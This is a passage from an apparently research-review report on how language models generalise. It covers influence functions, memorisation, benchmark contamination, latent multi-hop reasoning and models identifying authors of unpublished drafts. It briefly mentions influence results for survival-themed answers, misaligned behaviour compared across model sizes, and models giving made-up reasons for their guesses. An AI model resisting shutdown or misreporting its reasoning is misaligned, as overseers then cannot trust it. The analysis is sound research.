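The researchers suggest that a network's lower layers process the words it has already read, while its upper layers determine the next word. If so, learning about Pfaff as a word in the prompt would do little to help the network produce Pfaff as an answer. The wording could vary freely, so this isn't ordinary cue-matching. But a person who learned who the president was could use the fact in either direction, and these models apparently learned something narrower. The researchers caution that full training might transfer the fact in ways that influence functions miss.

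### Sums share their sources and facts do not

Researchers can compare which training texts most influenced a model's answers to several questions. This test depends less on anyone's judgement of what counts as abstract. If the model solves two problems by the same method, a text that teaches the method should help with both, whereas if it recalls two unrelated facts, each should depend on different texts.

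In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) estimated how documents in 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data influenced the answers of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. On three simple kinds of mathematics problem, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on answers to others of the same kind. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question. The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a general procedure instead of retrieving answers.

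Questions of the same kind usually look alike, so they could also share influential documents because of a cue in their format. The content of the documents makes that less likely, because a page of code doesn't look much like a mathematics question. The result is better evidence about how models reason than about the effect of size, since the 7-billion-parameter model is already almost nine times as large as the smallest one that Grosse and colleagues tested.

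Even facts were not always traceable to an obvious source. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ruis and colleagues found a supporting document among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Either the models drew on less direct evidence or the method missed the right document.

### Later evidence on size

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, give a reason to doubt that size changes much. They trained language models of different sizes on ten different selections of text and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Selections that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, though the small model took 175 times less computing to train. This held even on some tests where the small model's accuracy was no better than guessing. The agreement was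 weaker for their smallest models, with 40 million parameters, on two sets of questions and answers.

They also compared individual training examples, but only in image recognition. The training pictures that most helped a network recognise a given picture were largely the same across networks of very different sizes.

These results don't directly contradict Grosse and colleagues. Khaddaj and colleagues trained only language models smaller than the 810-million-parameter one, so they couldn't have observed a change above that size. Two models can also benefit from the same text in different ways. A small model might learn from an encyclopedia which names are common, while a larger one might learn what the people in it did, and the loss of both would fall.

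Sindlinger and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of size, though with models no larger than GPT-2 medium. They trained each model twice, once on a full body of text and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern. They then looked only at the questions that the first copy got right and the second got wrong, since the missing sentences had evidently mattered for those. One pattern was the agreement in "The boy hurt himself". In models trained on little text, the most influential sentences were more likely to contain the pattern itself. With more training, related sentences such as "The boy hurt his knee" had more influence. This resembles, on a small scale, the shift that Grosse and colleagues describe. But the models trained on the most text were also larger, so the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of more text, and it had only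 one training run for each amount of text.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that as models improve, the texts that influence a factual answer overlap more with the texts that state the fact. Those are the texts a model should rely on, so this suggests that weaker models rely more on incidental material.

### Measures of memorisation

Researchers use influence functions to look for the combined effect of many texts, and measures of memorisation to find how much of a single text the model has kept.

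The simplest way to trace an answer back to the training text is verbatim extraction, which Cooper and colleagues used on whole books. It takes little compute, but it also counts endings that the model could have guessed without memorizing them.

The strict but expensive test, which compares models trained with and without the text, deals with that problem. Its score is a difference between two averages, each taken over several training runs:

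$$\text{memorisation} = \text{average accuracy with the text} - \text{average accuracy without it}$$

Another approach is to estimate how many bits a model can store. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from storage. It estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would therefore have a capacity of 3.6/20 = 0.18 bits per token. If its loss on the text is 2 nats per token, recording the text exactly takes about 2.9 bits per token in addition to the model's predictions, so the model could store at most about 6% of the text, even if it used all its capacity for that. The percentage stays the same for a larger model if the text grows in proportion. This limit rules out a model having stored most of its training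 text, but it can't identify which parts a particular model has stored.

The prior-aware measure, which Tiwari and colleagues proposed as a cheaper substitute for the strict test, counts an ending as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

$$P(\text{ending} \mid \text{opening}) > m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{P(\text{ending} \mid \text{opening})}{P(\text{ending})} > n$$

*P*(ending) is the average probability of the ending after 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. For endings of four tokens, the researchers set *m* at 1%. They set *n* separately for each model, using endings that they knew were easy to predict. The example below uses invented probabilities and an *n* of 100:

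| | "The murder was committed by" + "John Doe" | An advert + its product code |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after its own opening | 2% | 2% |
| Average probability after random openings | 0.05% | 0.0002% |
| Ratio | 40 | 10,000 |
| Verbatim extraction | Memorised | Memorised |
| Prior-aware measure | Not memorised | Memorised |

In 1,000 attempts, the model would write each ending about 20 times. Without these texts in its training data, it would probably still write "John Doe" about as often, but it would almost never write the product code.

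On the 50 passages for which Tiwari and colleagues trained comparison models, their ratio correlated at 0.71 with the more compute-intensive measure. Among real examples, "South Atlantic Sea Zone", in what looks like a data file, scored 4,052, and "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" scored 3.0. The second score looks too low, because a passage about a special prosecutor ought to make that name much more than three times as likely as random text does.

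Larger models had memorised more sequences by both verbatim extraction and the prior-aware measure. But the share of extractable sequences that also counted as memorised under the prior-aware measure generally fell with size. Tiwari and colleagues take this to mean that larger models increasingly reproduce training text by generalising. They use "generalising" more broadly than this report does, to include knowing that a phrase is popular. Ruling out memorisation therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a deeper pattern or is matching a surface cue. For example, a model that writes "John Doe" because the name often follows talk of a crime hasn't memorised the sentence, but it may still be matching a cue.

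### Do the methods mistake shared words for dependence?

If an attribution method favours texts that share words with the answer, it will make any model look as if it only matches surface cues. To test a method for this bias, researchers need answers whose real source they already know.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, created such answers with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They continued the pretraining of nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and on variants of them, then asked short questions about the content. A method had to find the article behind each answer. As decoys, the researchers wrote "anti-documents", which kept an article's topic, names and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. They also put the questions in less direct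 ways, to break the link between the wording of a question and that of its source. These are the percentages of answers for which the right article, or a faithful rewrite of it, was among a method's first ten choices:

| Form of the question | Best text-search method | Scorer trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
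| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The text-search figures are generous, because the researchers picked the best of eleven methods separately for each model and form of question. They trained their own scorer on other articles, with the anti-documents as wrong answers, and let it use the model's internal activity. Both text search and the scorer did far worse on indirect questions, so much of a method's apparent success at tracing answers to their source may come from shared wording. Some of the drop may also come from indirect questions the model got wrong, since there may be no article behind those answers to find.

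Li and colleagues did not test influence functions, and their benchmark would need some care for that purpose because the models had also trained on the anti-documents. An anti-document about an invented explorer might influence an answer by helping a model produce the explorer's name, even though it lacks the fact in question and so doesn't support the answer.

Sindlinger and colleagues found this distinction in influence functions. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, they examined the ten most influential sentences for each answer. Only 19% of these mentioned both the city and the country, while 66% mentioned just one. This was partly an artefact of how the researchers adjusted the scores, which gave extra weight to very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But sentences about Paris alone may also make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital.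 Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the models evidently had other evidence.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find the documents that made a small model write toxic text. Training without the top 10% of these documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. The influence scores had mixed together ordinary function words that the documents shared with the toxic examples, odd tokens in harmless text, and passages that were actually toxic. The researchers then subtracted each text's influence on non-toxic examples and targeted individual tokens instead of whole documents. This recovered information that shared words had obscured in the scores, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and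 a tenth of its earlier level.

This kind of bias would presumably affect models of every size. It makes the result for the 52-billion-parameter model more convincing, because texts about survival topped its list despite the bias. The result for the 810-million-parameter model becomes less certain, because texts on the same theme may also have influenced that model, each too little to outrank a passage that happened to repeat the phrase "continue existing". Retraining could settle this for the smaller model. Researchers would train one copy without the passages that share the query's words and another without the passages that share its theme, then see which copy assigns the answer a lower probability.

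## Why gains between model versions are hard to explain

Influence functions and retraining need a model's parameters or its training data, and the developers of the best-known models publish neither, so outsiders mostly have test scores. At least seven things can change between two releases, and several usually change at once. When a new release scores 80% on a test where the last one scored 60%, it isn't necessarily larger, though people often assume it is.

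### Seven possible causes

| What changed | What the scores would look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger models in one family do better, especially on rare or difficult items | Compare sizes trained on the same data by the same method |
| Amount or choice of data | Gains are largest in subjects that the new data covers | Train the same network on the old data and on the new |
| Contamination | Gains on published questions but not on new, equally hard ones | Search the training data, or write new questions after the cut-off |
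| Practice on the test's format | Gains on every test in that format, but not on the same content in another | Give both models the same practice first |
| Post-training | The assistants differ much more than the pretrained models | Test checkpoints from before and after it |
| Time spent reasoning | Gains on problems with several steps, which grow with the length allowed | Set the same token limit, or require an immediate answer |
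| Willingness to answer | Fewer refusals, and often lower accuracy on the questions attempted | Count refusals separately, or require an answer |

These signs overlap. Extra parameters and longer reasoning can both help most with difficult problems, and contamination looks like practice on the format if the leaked questions all have the same format.

Even a modest leak of test questions into a model's training data can raise its score by several points. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions, as hard as the rest, were in its training data with their answers. If it gets all of those right, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, eight points more than it would have without the leak. A developer can look for leaks by searching the training data for long runs of words from the test, but this misses translations and paraphrases.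 Because many tests are online as a single file, outsiders can check whether the model gives the questions a higher probability in their original order than in other orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the chance that the original order gets a higher probability than all of 999 random shuffles is 1 in 1,000. This check needs the probabilities that the model gives to a text, which many commercial services don't provide, and it can't detect questions that leaked one at a time.

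A newer model can also score higher without any new ability if it declines fewer questions. For example, an older model might attempt 70% of the questions and get 80% of those right, for a score of 56%. A newer model with the same knowledge attempts all of them. It does equally well on the questions the older model attempted and gets 40% of the remaining 30% right, so it scores 56% + 12% = 68%. Its accuracy on attempted questions has fallen from 80% to 68%, but a report that gives only the total score will show a 12-point improvement. This matters especially for questions that assistants often decline, such as who wrote an anonymous text.

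Even with full access, a researcher may not be able to divide a gain among its causes. Suppose an old model scores 40%, new data alone raises the score to 50%, new post-training alone raises it to 45%, and both together raise it to 70%. The separate gains add up to only 15 points, so the other half of the 30-point gain appears only when the two changes are combined.

### What developers disclose

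In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

Algorithmic progress means getting more ability from the same amount of computing. It can come from a better network, better data or better post-training, so Kaplan's statement counts against raw computing as the main cause of recent gains but doesn't choose among the other causes. It doesn't reveal the size of any model either. Pretraining takes roughly

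$$\text{operations} \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. With 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train 200 billion parameters on 83 trillion tokens, or a trillion parameters on 17 trillion. The limit also covers reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, passes on from Anthropic. A reply to that post points out that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more.

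Anthropic and OpenAI now publish more about pretraining loss than about model size. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan released. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
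| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.)

The three Sonnets predicted text equally well, yet the last scored 10.5 points more than the first. GPT-4o and o3 also had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points more. Most of these gains therefore probably came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Better pretraining helped too, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, but it still scored well below o3. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

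Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. The evidence is limited because OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of its own code. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens with GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison with earlier models.

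Since early 2026, pretraining has started to matter more again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 reports that they found no comparable acceleration in capability scores, so a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in ability.

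Loss can fall because of the data or because of the network. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two by training small models with combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newest data reached a given test score with 12.0 times less compute than the oldest data, and the newest recipe with 3.7 times less than the oldest recipe. The two gains were mostly independent. But the largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than Anthropic's 10²⁶. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for useless text. Some recent datasets also keep the text that a classifier predicts will improve a model's performance, so part of the gain from data may come from practice on the kinds of questions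 in the tests.

### Two facts and a shortcut

These causes of a gain can be hard to separate even on a narrow task, such as naming the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. If a model can write out its reasoning, it can recall one fact and then the other. If it has to answer at once, it must work out 86 internally and use it to find radon. Hardly any text connects Tesla with radon, so a model that can do this reliably is generalising.

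But many questions of this kind have a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because she was born in 1984 and the Games were in Los Angeles that year. A model could get this right without knowing when she was born, because Johansson is American and her name often appears near "United States", which is a good guess anyway when a question asks for a country.

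To remove these shortcuts, Yang and colleagues kept a question only if the name at the start and the answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents from public training data. They also blanked out the name and dropped the question for any model that still got it right, since its answer might have been a guess. They dropped replies that contained the linking fact or listed several possible answers, and counted only questions for which the model answered correctly when tested on each fact separately. Without these controls, models appeared to combine facts about three times as often.

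On these questions, GPT-4o combined the two facts in 7.6% of cases without writing out its reasoning, compared with 92.8% when it could write it out. Without written reasoning, it succeeded 84.5% of the time when the linking fact was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only 5.7% of the time when it was a year. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 used a year and 166 a country. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% on a test with equal numbers of the two, so a change in the mix of questions could look like a large improvement between versions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because their training text more often presents facts about countries together.

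Model size made less difference. To compare models fairly, the researchers used only questions for which every model could recall both facts. Larger models did better in every family, but GPT-4o was only 6.7 points ahead of GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 2.4 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Size helped much more when the models could write out their reasoning.

The researchers could rule out shortcuts most thoroughly for OLMo 7B, because they had all of its training text in order. The model learned both facts for 110 questions whose answers it was unlikely to be guessing, and at some checkpoint it combined them correctly for 13. In 12 of those cases, it learned the separate facts before it could combine them. So even a small model can combine facts without ever seeing the name and the answer together, though it rarely does.

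### Invented facts

A search of public documents can't prove that a private training set contains no shortcut. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 sets of facts, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models the task. They used the other 243 sets for testing.

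The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and could combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. One possible reason is the order of the layers in which the facts are stored, since a model can use Hay to look up the birthplace only if it found Hay in an earlier layer. But if each fact were equally likely to be in any layer, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%, not zero. The researchers also forced Llama to learn the first kind of fact in its lower layers and the second kind in higher ones, and it still failed.

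The revised version of the paper also reports a success, so this limit may not be a basic one. The researchers taught Llama only the first fact, for example that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on its existing knowledge for the second, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Llama immediately gave the correct answer to about 20% of the questions that required both facts. It knew the second fact about 65% of the time, so it combined the two in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. Because Nadia is fictional, no training text could have linked her with Odersky.

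Llama could also combine two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce Hay as an answer, but in a form it may not be able to use to look up a second fact. They don't know why the model can combine the facts when one of them is real. Their results show that an artificial test can make a model look less able than it is, just as a shortcut can make it look more able.

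### From 9.7% to 60%

In January 2026, models scored much higher on a new test of real facts. Its questions connect facts that have little to do with each other. One three-fact question asks for the birth year of the woman who won the Oscar for best actress for a film released in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of gold. Gold is element 79, Sally Field won for a film from 1979, and she was born in 1946. The model has to answer immediately, and always choosing the most common answer would score under 5%.

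Some prompts also included filler tokens, which were the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. They contain no information, but the network does some computation at each one and can use all of it to produce the final answer.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best prompt) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
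| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On questions with four facts, every model scored at or near chance. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on this test, so the ability doesn't improve with every release.

Filler adds 14 points on two-fact questions for both Opus 4 and Gemini, more than the difference between GPT-4 and Opus 4 without filler. Filler only lets the model do more work in parallel. Unlike written reasoning, it doesn't give the model a longer chain of steps, because each token still passes through the same number of layers and the filler is fixed in advance. A model may therefore have the ability to answer these questions but need the extra tokens to use it.

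The figures for Gemini are less certain than the others. Google offers no way to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the researcher wrote the beginning of each reply to make the model answer directly, and counted the reply as wrong if it included any reasoning. But the service that passed on the replies might sometimes have left the reasoning out. The researcher estimated a little under a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated the scores. Gemini's failure on four-fact questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, since Claude Opus 4.5 got more than 95% of them right when it could reason in writing. Replies were also limited to 20 tokens, and raising the limit made little difference. The unusual prompt might equally have made Gemini's score too low.

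### Which explanation fits

Size is the most obvious explanation, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how many parameters these models have, so outsiders can't test it. Yang and colleagues found small differences between models in the same family, which suggests that size alone wouldn't take a model from 9.7% to 60%, but they tested older and mostly smaller models. Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear how the ability changes with size. A drop in size might explain why Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, but so might a change in data or post-training.

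The newer models may do better simply because they know more facts. Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the separate facts right, but there are no such figures for GPT-4, which scored 9.7% on the combined questions. If GPT-4 combined known facts as well as Gemini did, that score would mean it knew both facts for about 16% of the questions. That seems too low for questions about atomic numbers and the order in which US states joined the union, so missing knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.

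Recall of obscure facts may explain more of the gap between Gemini and Opus 4. On a version restricted to better-known facts, without the award winners, Opus 4 rose to 52% and Gemini fell to 53%. The researcher tentatively suggests that Gemini recalls obscure award winners much more readily. Another result points away from recall, though it compares Gemini with Opus 4.5 rather than Opus 4. When asked only to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death, Gemini scored 89.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When they had to use the sum to look up an element, Gemini scored 36.0% and Opus 4.5 only 7.3%. Both could recall the numbers, so Gemini's advantage was in using a result it had just calculated to find something else.

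Different training data could have the same effect. Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that a newer model would combine related facts better if its training text more often put them in the same document. Developers might also have trained newer models on artificial questions that link two facts. Nobody has tested either possibility for these models. The facts in the January test are so loosely related that the training data probably did not contain the exact combinations, but the test's author, unlike Yang and colleagues, did not search for them.

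The effect of post-training is also untested. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which might teach a model to do more of the work before it writes anything, or to leave more of it to written reasoning. Pretraining clearly plays some part. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found its models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining loss falls. But changes in size, data or network design can all lower the loss, so this finding doesn't show which of them is responsible.

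The prompt affects a model's score. On the questions that only ask for a sum, repeating the question five times raised Opus 4.5's score from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt had no worked examples. A 20-point difference between two versions could therefore come from how well each handles an unfamiliar prompt. The number of worked examples also differed between models, with 20 in Gemini's prompts and usually 10 in the Claude models' prompts.

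Researchers have measured the effects of guessing, filler and repetition, and have partly ruled out hidden reasoning. They can only guess at the effects of size, training data and post-training. Whichever of these produced the gain, it is still good evidence that newer models can use a pattern that no text states.

### Holding the other causes still

A researcher can isolate the effect of size by running the same conflict test on every model in a family, such as Pythia or Huang and colleagues' versions of OLMo. Even then, the result can depend on whether the models being compared were trained on the same amount of text or with the same amount of computing, as it did for OLMo3.

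Families of commercial models are less suitable, because the small ones may have different training data or may have learned from the outputs of the large ones. According to 机器之心, Anthropic post-trained Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as one batch and describes their pretrained models as increasingly large. Anthropic compared misaligned behaviour across the four models and found that it fell as they got larger. Conflict tests on the same models, before and after post-training, would show the effect of size better than any comparison between yearly releases, though only Anthropic could run them on the pretrained versions.

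Training on the test task means training a model on questions like those in the test, such as multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, but not on the test questions themselves. This isn't dishonest, but a model with a lot of practice will beat an equally able one with little. The problem needs a different remedy from contamination, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions before testing any of them.

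Suppose an older model scores 50% and a newer one 60%, but after the same practice on similar questions they score 66% and 68%. Most of the newer model's original 10-point lead probably came from earlier practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave more than 50 open models equal practice before testing them. Without it, newer models had clearly outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing, both on school mathematics and on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. With it, that advantage largely disappeared. Sudden jumps in ability at a certain model size also became more gradual, which suggests that the question format had hidden some small models' abilities.

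Giving both models equal practice can also hide real differences between them. If the practice teaches the older model a skill that the newer one already had, their scores will converge even though the newer model was better before the practice. The scores also don't show whether the models learned the deeper pattern or surface cues from the practice, since either can produce correct answers to the usual test questions.

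### Comparing gains on familiar and changed items

To test whether a newer version has learned deeper patterns or only matches surface cues better, a researcher can give both versions familiar questions and questions altered so that the usual cues no longer work. The researcher can then compare the newer version's gain on each set.

| Questions | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
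| Familiar | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Changed, first case | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Changed, second case | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

In the first case, only a quarter of the gain carried over to the changed questions, and the gap between familiar and changed questions grew from 20 points to 35. Contamination, more cues or practice on the usual wording would explain most of the improvement. In the second case, the whole gain carried over. The newer model still does worse on changed questions than on familiar ones, so it may rely on cues as much as before, but something else must have improved. That could be a better grasp of the pattern, more time to reason or fewer refusals. The comparison helps to show what improved, but not whether size caused it.

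Equal gains in percentage points can remove different shares of a model's errors. Going from 60% to 80% halves the errors, while going from 40% to 60% removes only a third of them. By this measure, the newer model in the second case improved somewhat more on familiar questions than on changed ones. In the first case, the newer model made only a twelfth fewer errors on changed questions, so the conclusion is the same by either measure.

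The researcher also needs enough questions. In the first case, the two gains differ by 15 points. With 100 questions in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points if all the answers are independent, so the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each set, the standard error is about 3 points. Giving both versions the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, because the effects of random variation in question difficulty partly cancel out.

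In Pleiss and colleagues' chess tests, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made 79% fewer illegal moves than GPT-4o in familiar positions, but only 25% fewer in near-familiar ones, which came from random legal moves. Most of the improvement was therefore tied to familiar positions. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in either group, so the extra reasoning closed the gap without any change in the model's size or training.

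Once researchers publish their changed questions, developers can train on them, deliberately or not. The next version may then improve on both the original and the changed questions because it was trained on them. Each release should therefore be tested on changed questions that are private or new.

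## How the tests apply when a model names the author of unpublished text

Anyone with old unpublished drafts can use them to test whether a model can identify who wrote them. The model can't have memorised a text that nobody published, and the writer knows the correct answer.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of a draft column into Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and asked who wrote it. The model named her. She then tried other drafts, some in genres she had never published in, and reported the answers in her article for The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*.

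| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column about a political television series | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Essay on a wartime film | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Part of a fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | not reported |

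A week earlier, Opus 4.6 had attributed the film essay to Elizabeth Sandifer.

Piper had switched off Claude's memory of earlier conversations and used its private mode. To check that her account wasn't revealing her identity, she asked a friend to run the tests on his computer and also ran them through the API, the interface that programmers use. The answer was the same.

The reasons the models gave were often absurd. Claude justified one answer by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film, which Piper doubts. ChatGPT said the college essay showed signs that its author would grow up to explain complex policy. Piper thinks the models made up these reasons after answering.

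Claude could not identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, but some of its wrong answers were people in the same social circle. Given one friend's messages from a group chat, it named Piper and another member of the chat. Given other passages, it named other mutual friends.

### Four explanations

The model may have recognised Piper's style, but it could also have reached her name in other ways. A writer can test each explanation at home:

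| Explanation | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The topic narrows the field | Use text on a subject the writer has never published on | The model still names the writer |
| The model tends to guess well-known writers | Give it other people's texts and count the false namings | It rarely gives the writer's name |
| Its training text included earlier accounts of this game | Try people who have never described playing it | It names them too |
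| It recognises the writer's style | Have someone paraphrase the text, keeping the content | It names the writer just as often |

Each test needs repeating in new sessions, because a single answer may be luck.

Off-topic text works like a conflict test because its subject points to other people. Hanania reports in *Can AI Replace Me Already?* that Opus 4.7 recognised Hanania's writing from about 500 unpublished words on the *Iliad*, a subject Hanania had never published on. Stevens, a minor blogger, describes a harder case in *Claude knows who you are*, where the text was a description of a jiu-jitsu move written for the test. The model reliably named Stevens when given the text, but not when given only the instructions.

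The topic of a text probably still helps a model identify its author. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, whose unpublished fiction Opus 4.7 recognised only after 1,441 words of a romance and 1,132 words of a science-fiction novel. It needed only 125 words of Piper's column. A text can also contain clues about its author's life even when its subject is new. Piper's college essay was about competitive debating, and she accepts that the model may have reasoned from that. The test also needs unpublished text. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a replication that used part of a book from 2019, which the model could have memorised.

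A reader of Piper's article suggested that the model had learned about the game. If the training text included Piper asking models to guess authors, her name would be a good guess whenever somebody asks that question. The reader thought this might also explain why the model named her when given a friend's messages. Carrigan's *Ask an LLM* is a written account of the same test with the older Opus 4.5, whose reply included reasoning based on the draft's citation of the sociologist Margaret Archer. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists research from as early as 2023 on what models can infer about people from their writing.

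In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills favours the explanation that the model recognises the style of a niche and names its best-known writer. Claude could not identify Mills, who has blogged for over ten years, even from a published post that included the blog's title. Another blogger reported that Claude attributed their own most-read post to Piper.

### Counting false namings

The habit would have to be strong to explain Piper's results. If Opus 4.7 gave her name for one in five texts by writers like her, it would name her for all five drafts by luck about once in 3,000 tries. If it gave her name for half of them, it would name her for all five once in 32 tries. These figures assume that the five answers are independent and that she left out no failures.

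Somebody who finds an unsigned text faces a different problem, because they don't know who wrote it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is right:

$$P(\text{Piper wrote it} \mid \text{model names Piper}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here *p* is the probability that Piper wrote the text before anyone asks the model, *h* is how often the model names her when she is the author, and *f* is how often it names her when she is not. Suppose *h* is 90%. The table gives the probability that Piper is the author once the model has named her:

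| False-naming rate *f* | Piper wrote 1 in 100 such texts | Piper wrote 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 90% |
| 1% | 48% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% |

The false-naming rate, *f*, matters far more than the hit rate. If *f* is 1% and Piper wrote one text in 100, a perfect hit rate would raise the probability that the model is right when it names Piper from 48% to only 50%.

Measuring a low rate of false naming takes many texts. If a writer tries 30 texts by other people and the model never gives the writer's name, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 texts without a false naming. The texts also have to come from people who write about the same kinds of things as the writer, in a similar style. Recipes by strangers would make the rate look very low, but the model had already named Piper as the author of at least one text by a friend.

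### Reviews, stories and Reddit comments

Most of the reports from April came from writers who had tried a few texts of their own and had a striking result to describe. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested 18,677 texts. They gave each model one text at a time, with no web search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. They used APIs because, in an early run, one of Anthropic's tools had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing that person's text, so Piper was right to check for this. These are the percentages of texts for which each model named the author:

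| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for the 2020 ICML conference | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Private reviews from six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
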